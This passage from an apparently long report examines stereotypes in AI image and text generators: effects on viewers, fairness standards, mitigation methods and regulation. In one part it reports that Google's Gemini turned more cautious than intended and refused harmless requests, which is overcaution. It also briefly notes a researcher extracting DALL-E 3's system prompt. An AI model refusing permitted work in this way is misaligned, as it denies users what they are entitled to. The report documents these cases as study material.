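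Participants who saw the AI-generated faces advanced 72.5 per cent of the 12 real candidates to interview, compared with 77.4 per cent in the group that saw unaltered photographs, or about one fewer interview for every 20 candidates. They also rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness, on scales from 1 to 7. The group that saw retouched photographs advanced 78.2 per cent of the real candidates.

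The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but the results for interviews and hireability were only moderately strong. After adjustment for testing three outcomes, both had a one-sided p-value of 0.037, below the usual limit of 0.05. The effect also did not clearly grow as participants saw more generated faces.

The effect of attractive faces is a poor guide to the effect of occupational stereotypes. People who absorb a stereotype expect reality to resemble the pictures. In this experiment, real candidates may instead have seemed worse by comparison with the pictures. The experiment therefore cannot show that pictures of male engineers would make an employer less likely to interview a woman.

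The study also used an unusually strong version of the effect. The researchers chose generated faces that people had rated 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness on average, compared with 2.99 for the real faces they replaced. Faces from the highest-rated generator in their audit averaged only about 5.2. The generated faces also looked more polished and had a different racial mix, so attractiveness may not be the only cause. The retouched photographs don't show whether it was, because the retouching was slight.

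Participants rated candidates for one job in one session, and could advance as many as they liked. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would still fill them, so if every real candidate's rating fell equally, that by itself would not change who was invited. Real candidates would lose interviews mainly to applicants who had used generated portraits, whom participants rated as slightly more hireable than applicants with real photographs.

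### Do the effects last?

Of these experiments, only the one by Guilbeault and colleagues included a follow-up. Participants took an implicit association test on linking men with science and women with the liberal arts, once right after the searches and again three days later. At first, the image group showed a stronger association than the control group, but not a significantly different one from the text group. After three days, only the image group still differed significantly from the control group.

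This is weak evidence that an effect can last for days. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit results only suggestive, because psychologists disagree about the test's reliability and its scores were less stable across the team's two studies than participants' direct ratings were. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether their effect lasted.

Sim and colleagues found that people who used image generators more often held more sexist views. Long-term exposure to stereotyped pictures could explain this, but so could other differences between frequent and infrequent users.

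### How much of what people see is generated?

One objection is that AI-generated images are too small a part of what people see for their stereotypes to make much difference. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion such images circulate online, but we can't judge the objection from that estimate without knowing the total number of images and how often people view the generated ones.

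The effect also depends on what the generated images replace. Guilbeault and colleagues found that men were already overrepresented in Google Images across 685 occupations, compared with the American workforce. If a company uses a generated picture of a male engineer instead of a stock photograph of one, its customers see the same stereotype. Generated images increase exposure to stereotypes only if they are more stereotyped than the images they replace, or if people use them where they would otherwise have used no picture.

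The objection is weaker for people who use AI heavily. A designer may look at dozens of generated pictures in a day, and a child may hear a generated story every night. Writing assistants are common in education, and *Contaminated Collaboration* cites a survey in which 92 per cent of students used AI in 2025. Some groups' exposure can therefore be much greater than a small population average suggests.

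### Do stereotypes feed back into training?

Generated pictures and text enter the training data for later models, sometimes deliberately, as with Stable Diffusion 3.5. Another concern is that this will make each new model more stereotyped than the last, but the presence of generated material in training data does not by itself show that stereotypes get stronger.

Glickman and Sharot demonstrated part of such a loop with a simpler task. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces in each group were more happy or more sad on average. Half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on those answers answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

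Another 50 people then did the task while seeing the network's answers. They had begun without a clear bias, answering "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time, but the rate rose to 61.4 per cent by the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become significantly more biased.

The amplification depended on the quality of the training data. A network trained on correct answers with a 3-point lean towards "sad" also showed a 3-point lean. When trained on random answers with the same lean, it answered "sad" every time. Because the random answers had no other pattern to learn, always giving the more common answer matched the data best.

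In this experiment, a model learned a bias from people, amplified it and passed it to other people. But the model classified faces rather than generating content, and the bias was unrelated to gender or race. The researchers also did not test a second round by training another model on the second group's answers. Their experiment with Stable Diffusion tested only how its pictures affected people.

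Even if an image generator amplifies its training data, stereotypes need not keep getting stronger. Suppose that women are 20 per cent of the mechanics in human-made images, and that a model always draws half the share of women in its training data. For the next model,

women in training data = (human-made share × 20) + (generated share × women in generated images).

If a tenth of the images are generated, women's share of the training data falls from 20 to 19 per cent and then levels off just below that. If nine-tenths are generated, it eventually falls below 4 per cent. If the model reproduces the imbalance without amplifying it, the share stays at 20 per cent however many of the images are generated. The danger therefore depends on how much the model amplifies the imbalance and how much of its training data is generated.

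## What would a fair output look like?

Researchers disagree about what should replace a stereotyped default. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, identifies three standards: equal numbers from each group, numbers that match real statistics, and pictures of equal quality whichever group the user names. *FairGen* (2025) describes a method for producing any chosen mix of people but does not say which mix is fair, because that may depend on the use. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, have the user declare a target and then check the pictures against it. They acknowledge that a declared target can be biased.

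### One hundred software engineers

Suppose someone asks for 100 pictures of "a software engineer". An even split requires 50 women. Matching the American software workforce requires about 20, since women were 20.3 per cent of software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

Worldwide figures are much rougher. The columnist Sánchez Pichardo cites International Labour Organization data, updated to 2025, in which men hold twice as many technology jobs as women. At that ratio, about 33 of 100 pictures would show women, but the data count everyone in the sector, so this is probably too high for engineers. The figure in Analytics India Magazine's *India Tech Sees Women's Workforce Share Climb to 32% in 2025* has the same limitation. Sánchez Pichardo also cites Mexican government data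 on software and multimedia developers and analysts, which show that women held only 18.6 per cent of these jobs in late 2024.

A standard based on where the user lives could use either the local workforce or the local population as its benchmark. Women made up 19.5 per cent of information and communication technology (ICT) specialists in the European Union in 2025, according to Eurostat data reported by Cyprus Mail (2026). Eunews (2026) gives shares of 12.9 per cent for Czechia and 27.8 per cent for Romania. Matching the general population would require about 50 per cent women almost anywhere.

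| Standard | Women in 100 pictures | Figures used |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50 | None |
| American workforce | 20 | Software developers, 2025 |
| World workforce | About 33 | All technology jobs, 2025 |
| Workforce where the user lives | 13 in Czechia, 28 in Romania | ICT specialists, 2025 |
| Population where the user lives | About 50 | General population |
| Unstated gender | None identifiable | None |

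All the numerical targets are far above what some models produce. In Gupta and Brown's Stable Diffusion pictures, women made up 0 to 3 of every 100 programmers and 3 or 4 of every 100 engineers. Their labelling software may have mistaken some women for men, but even if it missed half of them, the true figure would be at most about 8 in 100. People who disagree about the right number can therefore still agree that these pictures contain too few women.

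The target also depends on the job title. Women are 18.5 per cent of American computer programmers, 36.8 per cent of web developers and 50.6 per cent of software testers. A user who writes "software engineer" may not have any of these categories in mind.

Race complicates the choice further. American software developers are 51.9 per cent White, 39.8 per cent Asian and 5.4 per cent Black, and 6.1 per cent are Hispanic, a category that overlaps with the others. An even split depends on how many groups are counted. With four groups, each would get 25 of 100 pictures, which would raise the number of Black engineers from 5 to 25 but cut the number of Asian engineers from 40 to 25.

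Matching the workforce can also make small groups almost disappear. If race and gender were independent among software developers, Black women would be

0.203 × 0.054 ≈ 1.1 per cent

of the total. A set of 100 pictures would contain about one Black woman on average, and about a third of such sets would contain none.

### The case for each standard

The main advantage of matching the workforce is that the pictures do not mislead viewers about who does the job now. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which early image models came within five percentage points of American workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations. But the workforce is partly the result of past exclusion, and pictures that copy it may discourage the people who were excluded. The target would also change slowly. Women's share of ICT specialists in the European Union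 rose by only 3 percentage points between 2015 and 2025.

An even split between men and women avoids treating that history as a guide. The words "a software engineer" give no reason to show a man rather than a woman, and girls and boys would see equal numbers of people like themselves. An even split also works for requests such as "a smiling person", for which no workforce figures exist. However, someone who takes the pictures as evidence may conclude that women already hold half the jobs. This is a realistic concern, since AlDahoul and colleagues found that six pictures could change people's estimates of the share of men in an occupation.

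Using figures for the world's workforce avoids making one country's labour market the standard, but the world average may not match any user's surroundings. Local figures solve that problem, but the system then has to guess where the user is. A prompt in Spanish could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Los Angeles, and a designer in Prague may be making an advertisement for Bucharest. Guessing the user's race in order to match it would risk stereotyping the user. Local matching also means that people in more unequal places get more lopsided pictures.

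Leaving gender unstated avoids guessing and leaves room for non-binary people, whom all the counts above omit. Finkley and colleagues support inclusive neutral language, but they argue that neutrality is a poor general goal because it can erase women, as it nearly did in their animal stories. They quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who argues that visibility helps show people, including those outside a minority, that the minority belongs in society. They advise auditors to count neutral characters without treating neutrality as the ideal. Neutrality is also hard to achieve in pictures. A model can show an engineer from behind or only hands on a keyboard, but the hands still have a skin tone.

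Equal quality is compatible with all of these standards. A model should be able to draw a convincing Black female engineer when someone asks for one, whatever it draws by default. But a model could meet that requirement and still draw only men when the prompt doesn't specify gender.

### Different purposes need different standards

The case for matching the workforce is clearest when a picture illustrates statistics. If an article shows 100 figures to represent American software developers, about 20 should be women, rather than 50, because the picture is meant to show the actual proportion.

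Historical pictures should match their time and place, not an even split or today's workforce. Google's Gemini failed to do this in 2024 when it drew racially diverse Nazis. Accuracy sometimes requires showing more women than men. The six original programmers of ENIAC, an American computer built in the 1940s, were all women, so a picture showing them as mostly men would be wrong.

Fiction has no such facts to match. A novelist who needs one engineer can choose anyone, and following workforce figures would make four in five fictional engineers men for no reason connected with the story. But a realistic novel about sexism at a software company might need a mostly male office.

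Whether an image is fair can depend on where a company uses it. A recruitment advertisement with equal numbers of male and female engineers can show women that they are welcome to apply. The same picture on a page headed "Meet our team" would mislead applicants if nearly all the staff were men.

What counts as fair depends on a picture's subject as well as its purpose. In *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (2024), Cheng, Ruess and colleagues argue that developers should define fairness separately for subjects such as business leaders and poor people. In their small samples from two systems, pictures of successful people were more varied than pictures of poor or overweight people. A check that covered only flattering subjects would have missed this difference.

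### Why one picture cannot have the right proportions

A standard about proportions, such as 20 per cent women among engineers, applies to a system's output over many pictures, not to any single picture. If each picture has a 20.3 per cent chance of showing a woman, a typical set of four will show no women about 40 per cent of the time. With an even chance, this will still happen 6 per cent of the time. With 100 pictures, the margin of error around 20 per cent is about 8 points, which is small enough to detect a departure from an even split but too large to tell the American target from the European one.

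Cheng and colleagues treat all the pictures that a system makes, for all its users, as one long sequence. They then limit how long each group can be missing, counting only pictures of the relevant subject. With the same limit for every group,

largest difference between two groups' shares ≤ 1 − (number of groups ÷ limit).

If every five consecutive pictures of engineers must include at least one man and one woman, the shares of men and women can differ by at most 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, as in a split of 80 per cent to 20. The rule therefore permits a mix close to that of the American engineering workforce. But a system that chose men and women by tossing a fair coin would break the rule in about 97 per cent of 100-picture sequences, because runs of five men or five women are common. To follow the rule, the system has to track recent pictures and adjust its choices. Even then, one user might see only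 men, because the sequence includes pictures made for other users.

Other rules can favour a standard implicitly. Hao and colleagues suggest that a system could generate more pictures whenever a set's entropy, their measure of diversity, falls below a minimum. A set with 20.3 per cent women scores 0.73 out of 1, so a minimum of 0.8 would reject a set that matched the American workforce.

### Should a fair system ignore group differences?

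On the colour-blind view, fairness means treating people the same regardless of race, and many people apply this principle to gender too. The rule is simple, and anyone can check it by changing the group in a request and comparing the answers. It also keeps developers from deciding which groups deserve special treatment.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that this rule is sometimes unfair or simply inaccurate. The American military draft, for example, has applied to men but not women, so a model that describes the rules as identical is wrong. They found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded treating groups the same. They therefore wrote eight new sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Half the questions in each set call for a distinction between groups and half do not. Their two scores are

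difference awareness = correct distinctions ÷ questions that call for a distinction

contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions).

Both scores are necessary because a model that made every correct distinction, but also distinguished between groups in all the other questions, would score 1 for difference awareness and only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

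Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Instructing models to avoid bias usually lowered their difference awareness. In some cases, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither gender was after being given such an instruction.

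That is good evidence against a blanket instruction to treat groups alike, because the new answer is false. The questions about values are more open to dispute. One is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or White management analysts, and the expected answer is Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "neither", and the benchmark would count this political disagreement as a failure. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging the eight sets.

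Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models with low scores may be able to recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule to apply. They had ten models first judge whether a situation called for different treatment and then make a decision. This produced the best difference-awareness score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. However, that score does not penalise unwarranted distinctions, and giving models the correct first judgment did not always improve the final decision.

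Neither study settles who should appear in a picture of an engineer. Wang and colleagues left open-ended creative requests out of their benchmark because these do not specify whether to show the world as it is or as it should be. They suggest giving users a choice, as Google Translate does when it offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a gender-neutral Turkish sentence.

The colour-blind rule also gives less guidance for pictures than for decisions. A lender can ignore an applicant's race, but an image model has to draw someone. If its developer ignores race, the model keeps its existing default, and in the commercial systems that Balestrio tested, nearly everyone depicted was White.

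### Can an accurate association be a harmful stereotype?

Most software developers are men, so a picture of a male developer could be defended as typical. If men are 80 per cent of developers, this defence applies to a model that draws exactly 20 per cent women. It does not apply to most current outputs, because a model that draws the typical person every time turns an 80 per cent majority into 100 per cent.

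Philosophers disagree about whether a stereotype has to be inaccurate. In 2004, Lawrence Blum defined stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations that people hold on to despite contrary evidence. Erin Beeghly argued in 2015 that they can be true. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word, since a generalisation can do harm whether or not we call it a stereotype.

A true generalisation can mislead. Sally Haslanger (2011) considers statements such as "women are submissive". In an unequal society, the statement might describe a real pattern, but it also suggests that the pattern comes from women's nature. A picture of a male engineer has a similar problem, because it shows who does the job without showing why.

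Jessie Munton (2019) distinguishes between whether a statistic is accurate and how widely it would hold. Someone can know the correct figure for one place and wrongly expect it to apply everywhere. This mistake could easily happen with figures for technology jobs. Women's share of ICT specialists is more than twice as high in Romania as in Czechia, and in the United States women are half of software testers but a fifth of developers. These differences are hard to explain by a fixed aptitude or interest that all women share.

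Both arguments are about what viewers infer, so a caption explaining the imbalance could answer much of the concern, but generated pictures rarely come with one. Neither argument means that the associations should be removed from models. Wang and colleagues point out that a model needs to encode the fact that people associate women with shopping in order to recognise the stereotype. Klenk also argues against trying to remove all bias, and would distinguish biases that support creativity, style or cultural specificity from those that perpetuate injustice. That is a sensible aim, but people who disagree about justice will also disagree about which biases belong in each group.

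### Objections to correcting the mix

Some critics regard any deliberate correction as political manipulation. President Trump took this view in his July 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which lists the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs among its complaints. The critics' best argument is that users who ask for a picture of an engineer haven't consented to a company secretly applying its own view of what society should look like, potentially to millions of pictures.

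However, developers already influence who appears when they filter training images, choose settings and train models on people's preferences, so there is no unaltered output to return to. The result is often less accurate than a corrected output would be. Female programmers, for example, are nearly absent. The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Declaring the target, as Nizam and Davis propose, would largely answer it, but someone still has to choose a target for users who do not specify one.

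Other critics think that balanced counts are superficial. Generated stories, for example, can include more women and still describe them in stereotyped ways. A company can also publish evenly mixed pictures of engineers without hiring any more women. These are good reasons to look beyond counts, but counts still matter because a model cannot portray a group well if it never shows that group. A standard for fair output should therefore cover both who appears and how they are portrayed. For example, it could require models to show female engineers at work as often as male ones.

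## What reduces the stereotypes, and at what cost?

Several methods can make the mix of people in generated images much more even, and the best recent ones do so with little measured loss of image quality. But some methods override details the user specified, and others replace one imbalance with another. Researchers have tested these methods mostly by counting genders and races, which does not show whether the portrayals improve.

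### Changing the training data

Removing harmful images from the training data can make a model's gender bias worse. OpenAI filtered graphic and explicit images out of the data for DALL-E 2, its 2022 image model. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more images of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data, so OpenAI added a correction.

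For the next model, OpenAI made the filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this reduced the bias against drawing women, because a disproportionate share of the sexual images removed by the filters had shown women. The data may have sexualised women more often, or the filter may have learned a bias. A looser filter also lets in more of the material that the developer wanted to exclude.

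### Rewarding variety across a set of pictures

One form of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, is reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Scoring each picture separately does little for variety, because variety is a property of a set. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, therefore gave each picture credit for what it added to a set. Their method works as follows:

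1. The model draws several pictures for a prompt that describes a person without naming a race.
2. CLIP estimates how well each picture fits each of five perceived racial groups: White, Black, Asian, Indian and Latino.
3. For each group, the program finds the highest score in the set. It then adds the five highest scores together.
4. A picture earns credit for raising one of those highest scores. Another White face adds little if the set already has a clear one, but the first Indian face adds a lot.
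5. Training makes the pictures that earned credit more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

If every picture clearly belongs to one group, the average total score is the number of groups that a set can be expected to contain:

expected groups = the sum, over all groups, of 1 − (1 − group's share)^(pictures in the set).

If a model draws White people 80 per cent of the time and each of the other four groups 5 per cent of the time, a set of five pictures will contain 1.9 groups on average. If it draws each group 20 per cent of the time, the average rises to 3.4, the highest possible. The method therefore pushes the model towards an even split unless the developer gives the groups different weights.

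Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way and tested it on 200 new prompts about occupations, with 16 pictures for each. Because CLIP had supplied the training scores, a better result from CLIP might only mean that training had exploited CLIP's errors. They therefore also labelled the pictures with FairFace and with Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Neither had been used in training. The table converts their results into total variation distance, the share of people who would have to change group to reach an even split.

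| Labelling program | Used in training | Distance before (%) | Distance after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Yes | 46 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 57 | 28 |
| FairFace | No | 40 | 18 |

The improvement therefore extended beyond the program that supplied the scores, although no people judged the pictures. But when the researchers trained with sets of more than five pictures, CLIP's results kept improving while the other two levelled off. An audit that used only CLIP would have overstated the benefit of the larger sets.

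Automated scores for image quality and prompt matching stayed the same or rose slightly. A rival method, Weak Guidance, came close to the same racial balance, but its prompt-matching score fell from 0.222 to 0.156. PickScore, one of the quality measures, is the reward model that made pictures of women more sexualised in Abdel Magid and colleagues' experiment, so a steady score is little reassurance about how people are portrayed.

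The overall mix improved more than the mix for individual prompts. All five groups appeared in only 19 per cent of the 16-picture sets, up from 9 per cent, whereas a perfectly even generator would include all five in 86 per cent. The gains were smaller for FLUX.1-dev, where FairFace's distance fell from 49 to 34 per cent. Training FLUX.1-dev on prompts about people in general did not improve the gender balance of people at work, because its defaults for the two kinds of prompt leaned towards opposite genders. The method cannot restore a group that the model never draws, because there are no pictures of that group to reward.

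### Steering the encoded prompt

Embedding arithmetic, which Sambandham and Schön described in April 2026, leaves the model as it is and changes the numbers that represent the prompt. They first encoded prompts for ten jobs, with and without a word for a group, and calculated

direction = average of (encoding with the group named − encoding without it).

They stored 14 directions: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations of the two. When a user asks for a nurse, the program chooses a direction at random, in whatever proportions the developer has set, and calculates

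new encoding = original encoding + strength × direction.

Some defaults are harder to change than others. Pictures of carpenters switched to women at a strength of about 0.75, but pictures of nurses did not switch to men until about 1.5. Above 3, the pictures increasingly stopped looking like the job. The main test used a strength of 1.25, with 100 pictures for each of four jobs. The table gives the results for FLUX.1-dev with the combined directions. An entropy of 1 means an even mix. The last column shows how confident three other programs were, on average, that the person shown had the job.

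| Job | Gender entropy | Race entropy | Recognisable as the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 0.50 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.82 | 0.58 → 0.61 |
| Mechanic | 0.08 → 0.99 | 0.08 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.60 |
| Flight attendant | 0.41 → 0.99 | 0.18 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.00 → 0.68 | 0.21 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.57 |

An entropy of 0.68 corresponds to about 18 men in every 100 nurses. That is far from an even split but slightly above men's share of American nurses.

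FairFace supplied the labels but was not used to calculate the directions, so the test avoids the circularity that a CLIP-only test would have had for Onoda and colleagues. The paper describes all four jobs as new to the method, but it also lists mechanic among the ten jobs used to calculate the directions, which makes the test less independent.

The method also has an untested risk. The direction for "female" contains whatever the encoder associates with that word, which may include a smile or a pose as well as a woman's face. A steered picture could therefore show a recognisable female mechanic who is posing, where a picture of a male mechanic would show him working.

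### Steering each person separately

Embedding arithmetic makes the people within a picture more alike, because it shifts them all in the same direction. In October 2026 Sambandham and Schön published a remedy, spatially gated steering, which gives each person a separate direction. With FLUX.1-dev, which they ran for 21 steps, it works like this:

1. The model takes its first four steps normally, and the rough positions of the people emerge.
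2. A small detector reads the model's attention maps, which record how strongly parts of the picture are related, and outlines each person.
3. The program assigns each person a gender and race at random.
4. For six steps, the model makes its ordinary prediction and an extra one for each person, using a prompt encoding shifted towards that person's assigned group. The program applies the difference only inside that person's outline.
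5. The model takes the last 11 steps normally.

The timing is a compromise. Starting earlier changes the people in the image more reliably but damages the background, because the outlines are still poor. With a later start, too few steps remain to change anyone, which fits Chakraborty and colleagues' finding that gender tends to persist after the first steps.

Sambandham and Schön tested the method on 4,500 pictures of two to four people in 30 jobs. With steering, the average entropy within each picture, for race and gender combined, rose from 0.52 to 0.79. The largest racial group's share of all faces fell from 81 per cent to about 47 per cent, but the majority gender's share fell only from about 80 to 75 per cent. Since the program assigned men and women equally often, the steering must frequently have failed to change a person's apparent gender.

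Those figures came from FairFace, but 65 people also compared the pictures. They judged the steered pictures more diverse than the originals in 88.5 per cent of comparisons, and had no clear preference between the two sets, either overall or on how well the pictures matched the prompt.

The extra predictions take time. A picture took 7.8 seconds without steering, 12.3 seconds with steering for two people and 16.8 seconds for four, whereas embedding arithmetic added almost no time. More seriously, the method overrides details in the prompt, so if a user asks for "four male doctors", it will still turn some of them into women. Sambandham and Schön suggest adding a program that reads the prompt and switches off the steering for details the user has specified.

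### Rewriting the prompt

Prompt rewriting is much simpler because it needs no access to the model's internals. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a product-level correction that OpenAI introduced in July 2022. It applied when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without specifying race or gender, and it aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely as before to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. That figure measures users' impressions, so it does not show how closely the pictures matched the world's population.

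OpenAI gave DALL-E 3 written rules about depicting gender and race. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports an instruction to specify both in an unbiased way, especially for subjects with traditional biases, such as professions. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a version that the researcher Derek Leben extracted in December 2023, which called for different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". That rule was gone from the instructions a month later.

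Such rules can add unwanted details. Popular AI cites a developer who asked for a child named Kate making pizza with friends and found that the rewritten prompt gave the children five different ethnic backgrounds. Another user, making a storyboard, complained that characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next. OpenAI's developer interface still revises image prompts but returns the revised text, so developers can see what changed.

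Automatically rewriting users' prompts can worsen results even when the rewriting has nothing to do with diversity. In a study that Popular AI summarises, 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture, and automatic rewriting removed 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2.

#### Overcorrection

*Prompting Away Stereotypes* tested the effect of including an explicit diversity instruction in the user's prompt. Five models generated pictures of people in five jobs, first from a neutral prompt and then from one with the instruction. Human annotators labelled the pictures. The table shows the percentage of women without and with the instruction.

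| Model | Chief executive | Nurse | Software engineer | Teacher | Athlete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70 → 100 | 30 → 29 | 60 → 100 | 70 → 60 | 90 → 71 |
| Imagen 4 | 50 → 90 | 100 → 40 | 0 → 90 | 100 → 100 | 40 → 100 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56 → 33 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 43 | 90 → 100 | 40 → 22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0 → 60 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 |
| Grok-2 Image | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 0 → 10 |

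Women's average share across the 25 combinations rose from 52 to 75 per cent, but the average distance from an even split was 37 percentage points both with and without the instruction. In many cases the instruction overcorrected, replacing a set of men with a set of women. Teachers and nurses, who were already mostly women, usually stayed that way.

The racial mix changed in a similar way, with White people's average share of those labelled Asian, Black or White falling from 56 to 15 per cent. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all White to all Black, and its teachers from all White to all Asian.

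One likely reason is that the model draws each picture with no record of the others in the set. A request for diversity gives it no proportions to follow, so it may draw someone from an under-represented group every time. Each percentage is based on only about ten pictures, so a model whose true rate is about 70 per cent could produce a result of 100. But the reversals from 0 to 90 or 100 per cent are too large to be due to chance.

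### What went wrong with Gemini

The best-known overcorrection happened in February 2024, three weeks after Google let users of its Gemini app create images of people. MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024) reports that requests for Nazi-era German soldiers produced racially diverse groups, and that requests for figures such as the US Founding Fathers produced some non-White people. Google paused the generation of images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

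Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators. For example, someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. Raghavan identifies two mistakes. The tuning did not account for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests, although Google had not wanted it to refuse to draw any particular group.

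Google immediately switched off all pictures of people and promised significant improvements and extensive testing before they returned. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning had altered prompts, the model or both, so the episode is evidence against applying a correction without regard to context, whichever method a developer uses. Google's image generator draws people again, but nearly all of those in Balestrio's January 2026 tests were White.

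#### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI now tests for the same failure. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025, describes prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which the correct result has no demographic variation. The people in the new generator's images matched expectations 97 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for DALL-E 3.

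The new generator also produced a wider range of people when a prompt left gender and race open. Men made up 79 per cent of individuals, down from 86 per cent with DALL-E 3. The share of white people fell from 90 to 67 per cent, and the share of Black people rose from 0 to 19 per cent. But when OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, only 46 per cent of the prompts ever produced both a man and a woman. The company planned to add more diverse examples in post-training and hoped eventually to adapt the mix to the user's location.

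OpenAI's more recent reports do not show whether those plans worked. The *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report how well the systems block prohibited content, such as sexual or violent images, but neither gives the gender or racial mix of the people in the generated images.

### Acting only when outputs drift

The corrections described so far apply to every relevant request. Cheng and colleagues use runtime monitoring, which leaves most requests unchanged, to enforce their limit on how long a group can be missing. The monitor keeps a counter for each group, starting at the permitted limit. After each relevant picture, it resets the counter for the group shown and subtracts one from the others. When a group is about to reach its limit, the monitor adds an instruction to the next prompt.

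Their example uses pictures of business leaders and four groups, with a limit of 50 pictures. Requests for other subjects, such as a cook, do not count. If the first 47 business leaders are all Asian, the counters for the other three groups each stand at 3. The monitor must then act, because each of those groups needs one of the three remaining pictures. It requests a White leader, then a Latino one, then a Black one, and stops changing the prompts.

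A limit of 50 interferes with very few requests and keeps groups from disappearing entirely, but it still permits a very lopsided mix. If the model continued to draw only Asian leaders by default, they would make up 47 of every 50 pictures, or 94 per cent. A lower limit would give a more even mix but change more prompts.

The monitor depends on two other AI models. One checks whether a prompt is relevant and whether it already specifies a group, so a request for a male doctor should be left unchanged. The other labels the finished picture, and if the label is wrong, the monitor resets the wrong counter. The guarantee also holds only if the image model follows the added instruction. The published evidence is thin and consists mainly of one sequence in which the Chinese system GLM-4 drew a wider range of overweight people with monitoring than without it. The monitor may also be unfair to users,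 since the person whose prompt it changes may have seen none of the earlier pictures.

### Better scores, similar portrayals

To reduce stereotypes in text, developers mainly rely on instructions and post-training. A standing instruction to avoid bias is easy to add and change, but Wang and colleagues found that it can make a model worse at recognising real differences between groups. It may also lead a model to avoid gender, which carries the risk to female characters that Finkley and colleagues describe.

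Post-training can change averages without removing the stereotypes about particular jobs. In Gadhia and colleagues' experiment with OLMo 3, it multiplied the odds that a worker in a story was a woman by 3.14. Suppose that this applied equally to two jobs, one in which 10 per cent of the original characters were women and one in which 90 per cent were:

10 per cent women → 26 per cent

90 per cent women → 97 per cent.

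Women's average share would rise from 50 to 61 per cent, and the first job would look much better in an audit. But the second job would become even more lopsided, and the gap between the two would still be 71 percentage points. Measured by the odds ratio, the association between gender and job would not change.

Question benchmarks can mislead too. Training a model to answer "unknown" more often would improve its score on BBQ's ambiguous questions, but the model could still call women "warm" and men "ambitious" in reference letters. To find out whether a remedy changes portrayals, a developer has to compare what the model writes about otherwise identical women and men before and after applying it. For pictures, the comparison would include who is working and who is posing.

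## What do laws and standards require?

Few laws would stop an image generator from drawing every engineer as a man. Most rules on AI and discrimination concern decisions about real people, such as who gets a job, so they cover allocative harm much better than representational harm. China regulates generated content most directly, but its main test applies to one output at a time, so it cannot detect a skew across many outputs. The European Union's AI Act has no general rule on stereotyped content. In the United States, the federal rules that mention representation target deliberate efforts to correct it.

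### China

China's Interim Measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services that produce text, pictures, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4, as translated in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, bans content that promotes ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination. The same article in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) also requires effective measures against discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health. This duty applies to choosing training data and designing the model as well as to the finished service.

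In Article 4, discrimination by occupation more naturally means treating people worse because of their job, for example by insulting cleaners, so the word "occupation" may not cover stereotypes about who does which job. A set of pictures showing only male engineers would instead raise a question of gender discrimination, and Article 4 does not settle whether such a set can count as discrimination.

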